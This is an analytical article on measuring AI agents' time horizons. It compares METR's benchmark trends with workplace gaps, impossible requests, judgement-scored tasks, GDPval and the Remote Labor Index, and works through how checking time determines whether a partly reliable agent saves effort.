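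Naam accepts that a difference of this kind could be as large as tenfold, which would reduce his gaps from 33 and 41 to about three and four. METR found a factor of 5 to 18 when it compared newcomers with maintainers, and a factor of 18 would reduce the gap at OpenAI to less than two. But the comparison covered only a few tasks in one repository, so nobody knows which factor applies to OpenAI's research.

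Impossible requests also shorten an agent's horizons, and they shorten the 80% horizon far more than the 50% one. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of four hours and a k of 0.66, which gives it an 80% horizon of 29 minutes. Suppose also that 15% of the requests it gets are impossible, perhaps because a file is missing or two instructions contradict each other. To succeed on 80% of all requests, the agent has to complete 94% of the possible ones, which it does only on tasks shorter than four minutes. Its 50% horizon falls to 2 hours 20 minutes.

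Test designers try to remove impossible tasks because a task that nobody can do doesn't help measure ability. At work, people do get impossible requests, and a good employee would notice the problem and ask about it. Naam's adjustment is reasonable for comparing work with tests, but a manager who wants to know how many requests will succeed should include the failures on impossible ones. Naam reports that his conclusions don't change much either way.

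Unclear outcomes create a smaller uncertainty. If 40 of 100 sessions succeed, 45 fail and 15 are unclear, the success rate is 47% when the unclear sessions are excluded. The true rate is between 40% and 55%, depending on how the unclear sessions ended.

Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than forecasts from tests had implied. That conclusion depends heavily on the choice of 80%. In the table above, the 80% horizon grew by less than a third between March and October, but the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold, doubling about every five months, which is close to the rate on METR's tests.

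The two horizons grew at different rates because the curve became flatter. Agents improved a lot on tasks that take hours, but the curve implies that they still failed at many short ones. Impossible requests could cause this pattern, because they limit the success rate however much the model improves. With only two success rates for each month, it's hard to tell whether they do.

If the gap stays the same size, it amounts to a delay. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 20 months if horizons double every four months. If horizons at work grow more slowly than horizons in tests, as Naam believes, the delay grows and forecasts extrapolated from the tests get worse each year.

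### Tasks without an answer key

METR's November 2026 update includes research tasks that a program can't score. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises the MIT Technology Review article about the update, describes two of them. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and the METR researchers who scored the designs found none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

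The time a task takes people is a weak guide to its difficulty for work like planning an evaluation. Someone can write a plausible plan in an afternoon, but the plan is valuable only if the evaluation would reveal something important that existing ones miss, and an extra week of work doesn't guarantee that. By contrast, a programmer who keeps working on a bug can usually tell when it's gone.

Newer models do better at designing evaluations. METR rated some of them, including Claude Opus 5.5, as "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. A design can be above the bar and still not be useful, perhaps because the bar is a minimum standard and METR wants more than that before it builds an evaluation. The grades are ordinal, so we can't tell how far models have come towards useful designs.

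Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. One likely reason is the time experts need to score the attempts. If ten models attempt each of 20 tasks six times, and an expert needs 15 minutes to read each attempt, scoring takes 300 hours. A program could score the same number of attempts at coding tasks with hardly any human work.

Experts also disagree with each other. Suppose two philosophers reach the same verdict on 80% of arguments. If a model always agreed with the first, researchers who used the second's verdicts as the answer key would mark a fifth of its answers wrong. A model's score on a judgement task therefore means little without the score people get when graded against each other.

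### Tests built from paid work

Two tests use work that people are normally paid for and have people judge the finished product. One is GDPval, which OpenAI released in September 2025. Professionals from 44 occupations wrote its tasks based on their own jobs, and the finished products include legal briefs, spreadsheets and slide presentations. Other professionals in the same occupation then compared a model's work with a human expert's without knowing which was which.

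A month later, the company Scale AI and the non-profit Center for AI Safety released the Remote Labor Index. It has 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video, product design and data analysis. Reviewers compared the AI's work with the freelancer's and judged whether a client would accept the AI's version.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| How it measures a task's size | time the expert needed, about 7 hours on average | time the freelancer needed (median 11.5 hours, mean 29) and the price |
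| What counts as success | work at least as good as the expert's | work that a client would accept |
| Best result at release | 47.6% | 2.5% |

The two results come from similar dates, but one is nearly 20 times the other. Longer projects can't explain much of the gap. If a model succeeds on 47.6% of seven-hour tasks and k is 0.6, METR's curve predicts 40% at 11.5 hours and 28% at 29 hours, both far above the lower result of 2.5%.

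The type of work probably explains more. A legal brief is mostly text, whereas an architect's model or an animated video requires an agent to use specialised software and check whether the result looks right. Agents also do badly on computer-use tests where they must work from what is on the screen. The two tests also set different standards. A model could produce a spreadsheet as good as a hurried expert's that a client would still send back.

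Models have since improved, at least on GDPval, where OpenAI reported a score of 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025. Progress on the Remote Labor Index was slower at first. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the psychologist Gary Marcus guessed in May 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview would score under 20% on it, perhaps under 10%. That model had a time horizon of at least 16 hours on METR's tasks, which is longer than a freelancer takes to complete the index's median project.

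Both tests are closer to real work than METR's because people judge the whole result, but neither includes conversations with a client. The model gets a complete brief and the files it needs. A real client may change their mind after seeing a first draft, and part of a freelancer's skill is finding out what the client wants before starting.

### How often does an agent have to succeed?

Marcus criticises METR's chart because success half the time says little about reliability, which he considers the main problem with today's AI models. Whether half is enough depends on how long it takes to check the work. Suppose that a task takes a researcher three hours, an agent succeeds 46% of the time, and the researcher checks each result and does the task herself if it's wrong. The average time she spends is:

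checking time + 0.54 × 3 hours

If checking the agent's work takes half an hour, she spends about 2.1 hours on average and saves almost an hour. If it takes an hour and a half, she spends 3.1 hours on average and would have been quicker without the agent. The agent saves her time only if she can check its work in less than 1.4 hours, which is 46% of three hours.

This may be partly why researchers at OpenAI value agents that fail so often. Infobae reports that in an internal poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the company's latest internal model to working with a mid-career engineer and a 2024 model. They work for the company that makes the model, but they also use it every day. By October, more than two-thirds of the company's researchers were running four or more agents at once at peak times, so when an attempt fails, they probably lose mainly the time it takes to notice.

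Failures can take a long time to notice. According to TechRadar, work that looks finished may contain mistakes that take a person a lot of effort to correct. If an agent stops and reports that it's stuck, its user loses a minute. If it hands over a plausible analysis with an error in the third step, checking may take as long as doing the analysis. A success rate counts each case as one failure, and a time horizon doesn't distinguish between them either.
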